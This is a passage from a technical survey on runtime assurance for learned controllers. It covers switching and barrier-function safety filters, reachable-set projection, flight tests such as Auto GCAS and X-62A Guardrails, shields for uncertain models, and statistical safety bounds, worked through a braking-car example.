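With an implicit check, the safe set also depends on the backup controller. If the backup can only brake, the filter will stop a learned policy from driving toward an obstacle even when the vehicle could easily steer around it. Giving the filter several backup manoeuvres reduces this conservatism. Auto ACAS, a collision-avoidance system for fighter aircraft, considers nine manoeuvres.

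### Switching to the backup

The oldest way to intervene is to switch controllers. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system while a simple, trusted one stands by to take over. Lui Sha and others at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described this design in a 1996 report, and Sha later wrote about it in the article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

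Let F(x, u) be the next state after command u in state x. The switching rule is

u_act = u_des if F(x, u_des) is in the safe set, and u_act = u_b otherwise

where u_des is the command that the primary controller wants, u_b is the backup's command and u_act is the one that the system executes.

Suppose the car is 17 m from the obstacle at 12 m/s, where h = 0.6, and the learned policy proposes +2 m/s². After 0.1 s the car would be 15.79 m away at 12.2 m/s, and h would be 15.79 − 2 − 14.88 = −1.09. The filter therefore applies −5 m/s² instead, which takes the car to 15.83 m and 11.5 m/s and leaves h at 0.6. An implicit check also rejects the proposed action, because if the car accelerated first and then braked, it would stop only 0.9 m from the obstacle.

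Engineers also have to decide when to hand control back. An unlatched filter does so as soon as the primary controller's command is safe again, which can make the system alternate rapidly between the two controllers. This chattering wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. A latched filter keeps the backup in control until some further condition holds, such as the car coming to a stop.

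A safety filter has to check that the backup controller could still rescue the system. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) show in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that it can fail if it only simulates the primary controller for a few seconds and switches when a violation is imminent. The shield blocked coasting from 19 m at 12 m/s because the car could no longer stop in time afterwards. A filter that simulates only one second ahead would allow it, because the car would still be 7 m from the obstacle. Miller and colleagues note that a longer simulation doesn't solve the problem in general, because failure can become unavoidable further in advance than any fixed period covers.

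### Making the smallest safe change

Switching replaces the whole command even when a small correction would do. A barrier-function filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the proposed one. It limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the boundary of the safe set, h may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross it. Some authors, including Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, reverse the sign of h, so that negative values are safe.

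For many physical systems, the state changes at a rate f(x) + g(x)u, where the command u enters linearly. The filter then solves

minimize ‖u − u_des‖² over the available commands u

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. For the car, d falls at rate v and v²/10 changes at rate va/5. With α(h) = κh, the program becomes

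minimize (a − a_des)²

subject to −v(1 + a/5) + κh ≥ 0 and −5 ≤ a ≤ 2

The constraint simplifies to a ≤ −5 + 5κh/v. In the table, the policy always proposes +2 m/s² and κ is 1 per second.

| State | h | Switching filter | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m, 10 m/s | 18 | +2 | +2 |
| 22 m, 10 m/s | 10 | +2 | 0 |
| 20 m, 12 m/s | 3.6 | +2 | −3.5 |
| 17 m, 12 m/s | 0.6 | −5 | −4.75 |

The barrier filter intervenes earlier than the switching filter and brakes progressively rather than fully. The constant κ sets how early the barrier filter intervenes. With κ = 5, it would still allow +2 at 20 m and 12 m/s.

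Full braking always satisfies the car's constraint, so the program always has a solution, but only because h accounts for the limits of the brakes. If an engineer used the plain requirement d − 2 as the barrier function, its rate of change would be −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Researchers have developed higher-order barrier functions for such cases. The condition also assumes that the command changes continuously, so a computer that holds each command for 0.1 s may need a small extra margin.

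### Projection with reachable sets

These calculations predict one next state, but wind, slopes and worn parts make several next states possible. A filter can allow for them by computing the reachable set, which contains every state the system might be in after a command. It then considers only commands whose entire reachable set is safe, and chooses the one closest to the proposed command. Engineers call this projection.

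Suppose the car is 22 m away, travelling at 10 m/s. It holds each command for one second, and its actual acceleration can differ from the command by up to 0.5 m/s². Full braking then guarantees a deceleration of only 4.5 m/s², so the car may need v²/9 metres to stop from speed v.

| Command (m/s²) | Speed after 1 s (m/s) | Distance after 1 s (m) | Longest stopping distance (m) | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
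| +2 | 11.5 to 12.5 | 10.75 to 11.25 | 17.4 | No |
| −0.92 | 8.58 to 9.58 | 12.21 to 12.71 | 10.2 | Yes, just |

If the policy proposes +2, the filter executes −0.92. A switching filter would have braked at −5.

For the car, checking the fastest and closest possible state is enough. Systems with more variables need set calculations like those in offline verification, and if the computed sets are larger than necessary, the filter blocks more actions than it has to. The calculation is still much shorter than a full proof because it starts from only the system's current state.

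### Spacecraft docking and computing time

In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) tested each way of checking safety with each way of intervening. In their simulation, a 12 kg spacecraft approached another from almost 10 km away. Its speed had to stay below 0.2 m/s plus about 0.004 m/s for every metre of distance between them, and below 10 m/s in each direction. The primary controller, which was conventional rather than learned, ignored these limits and broke them when it flew without a filter.

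| Check | Intervention | Relative computing time | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Switching | 1 | Held the spacecraft at the limit |
| Explicit | Smallest change | 3.25 | Slowed it gradually before the limit |
| Implicit | Switching | 11.31 | Chattered |
| Implicit | Smallest change | 13.33 | Looked the same as the explicit version |

All four filters kept the spacecraft within its limits. Simulating the backup controller accounted for most of the extra time, even though each simulation covered only five seconds. Dunlap and colleagues therefore recommend an explicit check wherever engineers can find the safe set. Docking suits this approach unusually well because, by their calculation, the thrusters are strong enough to keep the spacecraft within the speed limits from any admissible state. The admissible set and the safe set are therefore the same, and engineers don't have to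 search for h.

The times are relative, so they don't show whether a spacecraft's computer could keep up. Hobbs and colleagues note that size, power and radiation tolerance limit the computers many vehicles can carry, which favours simple filters.

### Flight tests

The best-known safety filter in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. It repeatedly simulates one recovery manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g, and performs it if the simulated path comes too close to the terrain. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

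The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false alarm would probably make pilots do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. From this, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

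A barrier-based filter called Guardrails flew in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing autonomous control. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, believe it was the first such filter on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Its backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. A standard barrier filter with an implicit check would also have to calculate how the end of this turn depends on each of the model's eight state variables, which was too slow. Guardrails avoids this by mixing the two commands:

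u_act = (1 − λ)u_des + λu_b, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

Here h is the lowest safety margin along the simulated backup manoeuvre. λ rises from close to 0 far from danger, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the boundary, where the backup has full control. If the example car used this rule with β = 0.5, at 20 m and 12 m/s it would accelerate at about 0.8 m/s² instead of the proposed 2 m/s².

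Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of the forbidden airspace. It exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the filter limited only the commanded g-force and the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model's. Fourteen hand-picked tests provide little evidence about rare failures, but they show that the method works on a fast aircraft with a much simplified model that treats the jet as a point and leaves out wind.

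The tests also showed the drawbacks of conservatism. Guardrails began to intervene well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing against a limit, the aircraft bobbed as control passed back and forth. A steeper mixing function would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control near the limit, so Singletary and colleagues kept the gentler one.

Learned controllers have also flown the X-62A. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions flights for the US defence research agency DARPA, and a team that trained a neural network and had it flying the aircraft within six months. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a barrier filter to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. None of these three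 reports describes a learned controller flying the real aircraft with such a filter.

Some evidence comes from other vehicles. Miller and colleagues cite a 2022 flight test of a collision-avoidance neural network with run time assurance. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used drones in place of spacecraft. The researchers trained the controller in simulation, then ran it on the drones with run time assurance and no further training.

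### Learning when to switch

A filter may still be too cautious even if it switches only when waiting longer would leave the backup controller unable to keep the system safe. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the backup controller fails in every state except the starting one. The standard rule therefore never lets the primary controller act, even though it would have been safe forever. They propose training a learner to choose between the two controllers at each step, with a reward for using the primary controller and a penalty in unsafe states.

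They prove that a large enough penalty makes the best policy safe. If the system is deterministic and has n states, r_max is the largest reward for one step and γ is the discount factor, the penalty is

r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

The total discounted reward of a run is at most r_max/(1 − γ). If a policy that depends only on the current state ever becomes unsafe, it does so within n steps, and the penalty exceeds this maximum even after n steps of discounting. Any policy that depends only on the current state and has a return of at least zero is therefore safe.

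The formula is impractical for a large system. With γ = 0.995, as in the experiments, 10,000 states would require a penalty of about 10²⁴. Miller and colleagues replace n with the length of an episode. For 150 steps the penalty is about 420, but the argument then covers only those 150 steps. The argument also applies only to the best possible policy, which training may not find. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to the trained networks, which the researchers could only test.

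One of their simulated tests was adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another that moves at constant speed. The following car's untrusted controller always either accelerates or brakes as hard as it can. The table covers three combinations of starting distance and speed.

| Switching method | Time under the untrusted controller | Set-ups with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate ahead | 66–70% | 2 of 3 |
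| Reachable sets | 12–19% | 1 of 3 |
| Learned | 54–72% | None |

The violation by the reachable-set method is surprising, because the set of recoverable states it used in this test should have prevented any violation if the car started inside that set. In a further 100 random trials, neither this method nor the learned switch had a violation. By the 3/n rule, the learned switch's violation rate is therefore below about 3% with 95% confidence, which is far too weak a guarantee for a road vehicle.

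The learned switch was also faster than the reachable-set method. For an aircraft flying among obstacles, it took 3 to 4 ms per decision, compared with about 180 to 190 ms for reachable sets. With four aircraft following a leader, it took 6 ms, compared with 876 ms. But it wasn't always less cautious. When a vehicle had to avoid both its leader and a fixed obstacle, the learned switch used the untrusted controller only about 52% of the time, compared with about 77% for the reachable-set method.

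### Repairing actions with a learned predictor

MORTAR, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MORTAR*, present as a runtime repair framework, has neither a backup controller nor a model of the physics. It learns to predict the robustness of an STL formula instead:

1. Run the trained policy 5,000 times with random noise in its actions, so that enough runs fail.
2. Label every action in a run with the robustness of the whole run.
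3. Train a small network to predict this number from the state and the action.
4. During operation, execute the policy's action if the predicted robustness is at least zero.
5. Otherwise, change the action in the direction that raises the prediction, for at most three rounds.

Wang and colleagues tested MORTAR on a simulated robot arm with five tasks and two policies per task. The predictor classified 83 to 94% of actions correctly. Most improvements were small. Success at putting a peg in a hole rose from 82% to 86% with one policy and from 92% to 98% with the other. For one of the ball-balancing policies, success fell from 100% to 93% in one of the paper's tables but did not change in another. The formulas mostly describe completing the task, such as bringing the gripper close to a target, so these results provide little evidence about preventing collisions.

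The repairs added an average of 1.3 ms to each step, bringing the average step to 8.8 ms. A controller that acts 60 times a second has 16.7 ms for each step, so MORTAR is fast enough for real-time use.

It does not guarantee safety, though. The same network detects bad actions and checks the repairs, so its errors in detection can carry over to the check. The repair method also comes from research on adversarial examples, where it finds small input changes that cause a network to make errors, so it could find an action that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. The predictor works only for the policy and task that produced its data, so engineers have to train a new one whenever the policy changes.

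### What engineers still have to prove

Run time assurance requires proof of safety for the parts around the learned controller rather than for the controller itself. Hobbs and colleagues describe two schools of thought about the backup controller. One holds that engineers should verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic to the highest standard, so that the primary controller needs no certificate. An ASTM standard for unmanned aircraft follows this approach.

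The other approach allows an unverified backup, which could be a neural network. At each step the backup proposes a complete escape plan, and the filter simulates it. If the plan reaches the backup set safely, the filter stores it. If a later plan fails this check, the system follows the last stored one. The example car might store "brake fully for 2.4 s, then stand still" and use it when the next plan fails the check. Engineers don't have to prove anything about how the backup finds its plans, but they do have to prove that the backup set is safe, the checking program is correct and the simulation matches the vehicle.

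A system with several backup controllers also needs an argument that they are safe together. An aircraft may have one manoeuvre for avoiding the ground and another for staying out of forbidden airspace. Each may be correct by itself, but pulling up to avoid the ground may carry the aircraft into the forbidden airspace. One design that Hobbs and colleagues discuss handles the most urgent danger first, even though this may break the other limit. A combined system can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

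Even a single backup proved to prevent one accident can cause another. Full braking keeps the example car from hitting the obstacle, but a truck close behind may hit the car. The requirements for Auto GCAS therefore also list situations in which it must not act, including landing and aerial refuelling.

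## What happens when the safety model is wrong or missing

A proof that the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic are correct depends on the real car braking like the simulated one. The example car's shield assumes full braking slows the car at 5 m/s². It therefore allows one second of acceleration when the car is 30 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, which takes the car to 19 m and 12 m/s. At the assumed braking rate, the car then needs 14.4 m to stop and has 17 m before it comes too close. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², it needs 24 m. The shield commands full braking from that moment on, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s.

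No check failed until the accident was unavoidable. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that a safety proof applies to the real system only as far as its model is adequate. The same is true of shields, barrier functions and simulated backup manoeuvres.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) states that most shields require the safety-relevant dynamics, which engineers seldom know in practice. People who favour lightweight formal methods think that engineers can usually model the few quantities that matter for safety. Researchers have developed several ways to handle unknown dynamics, which differ in how much someone must know before the learner takes its first action.

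### A model wide enough to include the wet road

The simplest remedy is a model that includes every behaviour the real system might show. As in the Hamilton-Jacobi game, the shield uses the weakest braking in a range, here 3 to 5 m/s². The table shows how far from the obstacle the car must be to stop in time under three assumptions about its weakest braking.

| Speed (m/s) | At least 5 m/s² | At least 3 m/s² | At least 1 m/s² |
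|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 m | 6.2 m | 14.5 m |
| 10 | 12 m | 18.7 m | 52 m |
| 15 | 24.5 m | 39.5 m | 114.5 m |

If the shield had assumed braking of 3 m/s², it would have blocked the acceleration at 30 m, and the car would have stopped in time on the wet road. This protection starts with the first training episode and needs no data from the learner. The engineer only has to know a deceleration that the brakes can always achieve.

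The drawback is that the car drives on dry roads as if they were wet. If the model also covered ice, where the car can brake at perhaps 1 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s would have to start braking 52 m away. Without ice in the model, there is no guarantee on an icy day. Caution can also help the agent learn. In a grid world where a hostile character chases the agent, Pranger and Könighofer computed a shield based on the pursuer's worst possible moves. The agent could then concentrate on reaching its goal instead of learning evasion by being caught.

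### Checking the model while the car drives

Engineers who don't want to plan for the worst road every day can try to detect when the model stops being true. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe how to derive such a check from a safety proof:

1. The engineer models the controller and the physics together and proves in a theorem prover that the model is safe.
2. The prover turns the model into an arithmetic formula that compares the measurements before and after one control step. The formula is true only if the model could have produced that change.
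3. The system evaluates the formula at every step and hands control to a fallback when it is false.

One part of the formula, the controller monitor, checks whether the proof permits the chosen action. The full model monitor also checks the physics. For a car that brakes for t seconds without coming to rest, it requires

v⁺ = v − 5t and d⁺ = d − vt + 5t²/2

where v⁺ and d⁺ are the new speed and distance. From 19 m and 12 m/s, one second of braking should bring the car to 9.5 m at 7 m/s. On the wet road the car arrives at 8.5 m and 9 m/s, so the formula is false. An ordinary Simplex design checks only whether the command is safe according to the model. ModelPlex also tests the model, and it comes with a proof that its formula is the right one.

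Real measurements never match such equations exactly. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) therefore lets the actual effect of a command differ from the intended one by up to a fixed amount Δ, for example because of wheel slip. If Δ is 0.5 m/s², the car's speed after a second of braking may be between 6.5 and 7.5 m/s, so a reading of 9 m/s still raises the alarm.

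The alarm comes too late for the car. A monitor can replace a bad command before it reaches the brakes, but Mitsch and Platzer point out that a wrong model can be detected only through its physical effects. Even a monitor that ran every 0.1 s would first detect the weak brakes at 11.7 m/s, when the car needs 22.8 m to stop and has 15.8 m. The fatal decision to accelerate was made one second earlier, before the car had braked, so no measurement could have revealed the problem.

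Mitsch and Platzer's fallback is provably safe only if there is a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model. Without one, they write, guarantees are impossible. For the car, the limit would be that the brakes always deliver at least 3 m/s², and the fallback would have to start at the distances in the table's 3 m/s² column. The monitor helps detect false assumptions, especially when the deviation is small or the car is far from danger, but engineers still need the wider safety margin.

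### Letting the learner depart from a failed model

The system must still act after an alarm, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) handles this with an algorithm called justified speculative control. While the last observed step fits the model, the learner may choose only actions that the proof permits. When the step doesn't fit, the learner may choose any action, because a list of safe actions from a wrong model is no longer justified and might even exclude the one action that would help.

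Fulton and Platzer prove that the learner never reaches an unsafe state if the model is accurate, whichever learning algorithm it uses. They tested the method with Q-learning on a simulated car that follows another car, then ran the trained policies from each of 12,848 starting states in which a safe course existed. In a second test, an error that the model did not allow for moved the cars 2 units closer together with a probability of 5%. The table gives the results after 100,000 training steps.

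| Test | Method | Crashed | Lost the car in front | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Position errors | Justified speculative control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Position errors | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The restriction prevented crashes and produced more successful runs. But the restricted policy lost the car in front from 96% of starting states, so it was safe mostly because it braked too much. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner, whenever the model had failed, for getting back to a situation that the model describes. With errors half the time, the number of starting states that led to a crash fell from 41 to 34.

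Departing from the model carries no safety guarantee. On the wet road, at 8.5 m and 9 m/s, the rule would allow the car to accelerate, and a learner that has never been in that situation has not learned to brake there. Full braking would at least reduce the speed of the collision, so a fixed fallback is better in this case. Departing makes more sense when the fallback makes things worse, as when hard braking locks the wheels and gentler braking would stop the car sooner. The low crash counts in the second test don't show which approach is safer, because each error was a single jump after which the model was correct again, so the learner rarely had to act without the model for long.

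### Keeping several models at once

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) later tested a persistent error by multiplying every acceleration by an unknown factor that stayed the same throughout an episode. Over 1,000 training episodes, the paper's new algorithm had no crashes, compared with 204 for justified speculative control, and earned much more reward.

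The new algorithm, model update learning, starts with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof. It takes only actions that are safe in all of them, and it discards a candidate when an observation contradicts it. Suppose the example car has three candidates, with braking at 3, 4 and 5 m/s². At 30 m and 10 m/s it may not accelerate, because it would then collide if it had the weakest brakes. If it brakes fully for one second and its speed drops to 5 m/s, only the 5 m/s² candidate remains, and the car can then drive less cautiously. A more active version of the algorithm looks for safe actions that tell the candidates apart, such as testing the brakes while there is plenty of room.

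Someone has to supply the candidate models. Fulton and Platzer describe programs that generate them by modifying an existing model and repairing its proof at the same time. One program adds a disturbance to the equations of motion and tightens the controller's conditions to account for it. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle.

The safety theorem assumes that one of the candidate models is correct and stays correct. A car that tests its brakes on dry asphalt will discard the 3 m/s² candidate, and if it then reaches a wet patch, the theorem no longer guarantees its safety. The engineer could add a candidate in which the braking may change between 3 and 5 m/s² at any moment. No brake test on a dry road can rule that candidate out, so the car would be safe on the wet patch but would always have to leave enough room to stop at 3 m/s², even on dry roads.

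Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, also criticise the 2018 method. They accept that steering back toward the modelled situations works when errors are small and occasional, but consider it unprincipled. They would prefer the system to work out why its prediction failed, build a corrected model and derive new control rules with a new proof. In exploratory experiments, a program that learned the effects of its own actions found much better restrictions than those its designers had written in advance.

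### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

Sometimes the engineer knows what can happen but not how often. The example car's probabilistic shield was built on an assumed 1% chance of brake failure, but in practice an engineer would have to estimate that figure from tests. If the brakes worked in each of 100 tests, the obvious estimate would be zero, and a shield built on it would make no allowance for brake failure.

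Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each estimated probability with a range that contains the true value with high confidence. They compute the range using the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method for count data. At 95% confidence, it gives the following ranges.

| Brake tests | Failures | Single estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.5 to 1.8% |
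| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.8 to 1.2% |

The shield then assumes that an adversary picks the worst probabilities within the intervals. As in the method for dividing up risk in advance, the learner assigns part of its risk budget to each possible next state, and the shield checks this division against those probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows meets the limit. Under some further conditions, the shield also allows every policy that is safe for all probabilities within the intervals, so any unnecessary caution comes only from a lack of data.

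The 95% in the table applies to each interval separately, but the guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct at once, so the permitted error has to be divided among them. With 10,000 possible transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have a probability of error of at most 5 in a million. At that level, 100 tests without a failure show only that the failure probability is below about 12%.

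The method needs a finite set of safety-relevant states and samples of every action in each state. It also needs a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for each, because no number of samples can show that a transition never happens. The guarantee covers all of the shielded training, but only after the samples have been collected. Suppose the example car's grid covers 40 m of distance and 15 m/s of speed in steps of 1 m and 1 m/s. With 600 cells and three actions, collecting 20,000 one-second samples of each combination would take 10,000 hours of driving. Some of those samples start 3 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s. In practice, the samples have to come from a simulator, as they did in the experiments.

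Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and the game Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. Their shields met the required probability of safety throughout, and their reward approached that of a shield with perfect knowledge as the samples increased. Shields built from single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently violated the safety requirement when samples were few. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples gave such wide intervals that no shield could meet the requirement. Each measured safety rate rests on 15 episodes for each of three training runs, which is too few to confirm that a strict requirement is met, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the measurements.

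*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids a separate sampling phase by updating the model, the shield and the policy together as the learner acts. It assumes that the states and the possible transitions are known and that the environment doesn't change. The last assumption is a strong one for a car. If all the brake tests take place on dry roads, more tests only narrow the interval around an estimate that is wrong in the rain.

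### Learning the risk itself

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) goes further and learns which actions are dangerous. It jointly trains a task policy to maximize reward and a backup policy solely to minimize the probability of ever violating the requirement. Before each action, the shield estimates how likely a violation would be if the system took this action and then followed the backup policy forever. If that probability is below the limit for the step, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The limits for all the steps add up to no more than the total permitted risk, which prevents small risks from accumulating unnoticed.

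The promise depends on how the system obtains these probabilities:

- In exact mode it knows the transition probabilities and calculates the risk. The guarantee holds from the first episode.
- In model-based mode it estimates the transition probabilities by counting what happened. The guarantee starts after it has tried every action in every state often enough.
- In model-free mode it estimates the risk directly from experience, without a model. The guarantee holds once the estimates have converged, which may take unlimited time.

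The learning modes also assume that harm, once unavoidable, occurs within a known number of steps, called the horizon. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a car that is past its minimum stopping distance and must collide within a bounded time. On the wet road, the car at 19 m and 12 m/s comes within 2 m of the obstacle in less than two seconds even under full braking, so a horizon of a few seconds is enough. Harm that builds up slowly, such as wear, would need a much longer horizon. All the modes also require a backup policy that is safe enough from the starting states.

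For model-based mode, the number of visits to each state and action must be of the order of

(H/ε)² |S| log(|A||S|/δ)

where H is the horizon, ε the permitted error in a step's risk, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the chance that the check is wrong. With the car's 600 cells, three actions, a horizon of 5, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 160 billion visits, leaving aside a constant factor. The learner would also have to make them in the dangerous states, before it has any guarantee. No real car could train this way, so the theorem shows that the method is sound in principle and says little about the safety of early training.

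The method did far better in experiments than the formula suggests. In grid worlds, control tasks and games small enough for tabular methods, it reached the required safety probability in almost every case, and the exceptions were mainly the larger ones. Competing methods, including CPO and Lagrangian methods, were less consistent. These results are averages over the last 100 training episodes, when the estimates are most accurate. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the method, in exact mode, with a shield that divides risk among all possible next states. RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks. In the media-streaming task its measured safety was 95.1%, slightly below the required 96%, a gap small enough to be sampling error.

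For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli replaced the tables with DreamerV3, a learner that predicts future observations with a neural network. They tested it on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. One requirement was to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG earned more reward than the comparison methods and had few violations. The guarantee carries over only if the network's predictions are accurate enough, which the experiments can't establish for situations the network has never seen.

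### Staying close to a policy with a good record

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, need no model of the environment at all. They start with a policy that already behaves safely, called the base policy, and run it many times to find an upper limit ε_base on its probability of a violation. A new policy may then differ from it, but no action may become more than α times as likely as before in any state. If an episode has at most T steps, the new policy's probability of a violation is at most

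ε_base × α^T

The probability of a run is the product of the environment's probabilities, which are the same for both policies, and the probabilities of the T actions. Each action is at most α times as likely as before, so each run that ends in a violation is at most α^T times as likely, and so is a violation overall.

The system enforces the limit by projecting each proposed distribution of actions onto the closest permitted one. It also does this during training, so the bound applies to every training episode. But it applies to each episode separately, so a 10% bound would allow up to 100 violations on average in 1,000 episodes.

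Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit while avoiding a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy showed with very high confidence that it failed in at most 0.9% of episodes. The new policy's task was to arrive sooner.

| α | Guaranteed limit on violations | Average time to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 14.0 steps |
| 1.12 | 10% | 13.7 steps |
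| 1.25 | About 100% | Little further change |
| 100 | None | 12.0 steps |

The time for α = 100 comes from a policy trained with the projection in place. The trip was thus 2% shorter when the guaranteed limit on risk was ten times higher. The actual risk was much lower than that limit. From 1,000 test runs at each setting, Cloete and colleagues calculated a violation probability of at most about 2.5%, even at α = 100. The guarantee is therefore correct but far too pessimistic to show how safe the improved policy is.

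The limit also rises with every extra step. Episodes here had at most 21 steps, and only because the researchers had made the controller act ten times less often than usual. With 100 steps, which a car acting every 0.1 s takes in ten seconds, α = 1.05 would already push the limit above 100%.

The method also needs a base policy, which in the experiment came from ordinary reinforcement learning in simulation, with no protection against violations. On a real machine, engineers would need a controller that is already safe and varies its actions at random, because the method can only make actions the controller already takes more or less likely.

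The theorem also holds even if the environment changes, as long as no outcome becomes more than α times as likely. The wet road doesn't meet this condition if the test runs were all on dry roads. A speed of 9 m/s after a second of full braking from 12 m/s had a probability of zero in those runs, so no finite α is large enough.

### Whether a statistical bound is enough

The table compares what each method requires with what it promises.

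| Method | Needed beforehand | Promise | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide model | Limits on the system's behaviour | No violation within those limits | Yes |
| ModelPlex with a fallback | A proved model and a limit on deviations | No violation while the model fits, and a safe recovery from limited deviations | Yes |
| Justified speculative control | A proved model | No violation while the model is accurate | Only while it is accurate |
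| Model update learning | A set of proved models that includes the true one | No violation | Yes |
| Robust shielding | A finite set of states, samples of every action, and the possible transitions or their minimum probability | A limit on the violation probability, with a chosen confidence | Yes, after sampling |
| RECREG, learning modes | A finite set of states, a horizon and a good enough backup | A limit on the violation probability | Only after enough experience |
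| SPoRt | A safe, randomized policy with a test record | A limit that grows with α and episode length | Yes |

The last three guarantee only that violations are unlikely. Fulton and colleagues reject a purely statistical safety case for self-driving cars for the familiar reasons that it requires too much driving and must be redone after every change. They cite the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX and of an Uber test car in Arizona as warnings against assuming that a modified system is as safe as the original. SPoRt does extend a bound to a modified policy, but in its experiment the bound became useless at α = 1.25.

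The figures support the argument about the amount of driving. Even 10,000 runs of SPoRt's base policy only gave a limit of 0.9%, which is close to a 1% crash rate. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars making ten trips each per day would have 100 crashes a day. Like the conformal monitor's average, such a limit can hide a rare condition in which the car always crashes. If one trip in 10,000 is on ice, 10,000 test runs have a 37% chance of including no ice.

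Robust shielding carries another risk because its intervals are correct only at a chosen confidence level. If they miss the true probabilities, the violation limit may fail for every trip the car makes. If a regulator approved 100 such shields, each built from its own data at 95% confidence, up to five on average would have at least one wrong interval.

Defenders of statistical methods can reply that proofs rely on measurements too. Engineers learn that the brakes never deliver less than 3 m/s² by testing brakes, and a finite number of tests can't show "never". A random sample does support conclusions about further runs under the same conditions, so Mitsch and Platzer go too far when they argue that, without a model, tests establish nothing beyond the cases tested. But that the conditions are the same is also an assumption about the world, and it is much harder to check from inside a moving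 car than a braking figure is.

The better argument for a formal model is that engineers can measure physical properties such as braking instead of a crash rate. They can test brakes on many surfaces in a day without hitting anything, the results stay valid when the policy changes, and a monitor can compare them with the car's behaviour on the road. Measuring a crash rate requires complete runs with the finished controller. For a delivery robot that is allowed to bump into a kerb in 1% of its runs, a bound on the collision rate from complete runs is good enough. For collisions at speed, none of these experiments collected nearly enough data for such a bound.

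## What runtime intervention does to learning and performance

An override changes the experience an agent learns from, even when the override's safety model is correct. Supporters expect the agent to learn faster, because it never crashes and so spends all its time in situations worth learning about. Critics expect that the agent will never learn why some actions are dangerous and will fail once the override is removed. Experiments have found both faster learning and failure after removal.

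### What the learner records after an intervention

Suppose the example car is 19 m from the obstacle at 12 m/s, where the shield allows only braking. The policy proposes accelerating, but the shield brakes. The learner can store either the proposed action or the executed one, and it can subtract a penalty for the intervention. The table shows the reward the learner would associate with each action if braking here leads to a total future reward of 5, a crash leads to −20, and the penalty is 1.

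| Training method | Accelerate | Coast | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | −20 | −20 | 5 |
| Shield, proposed action stored | 5 | 5 | 5 |
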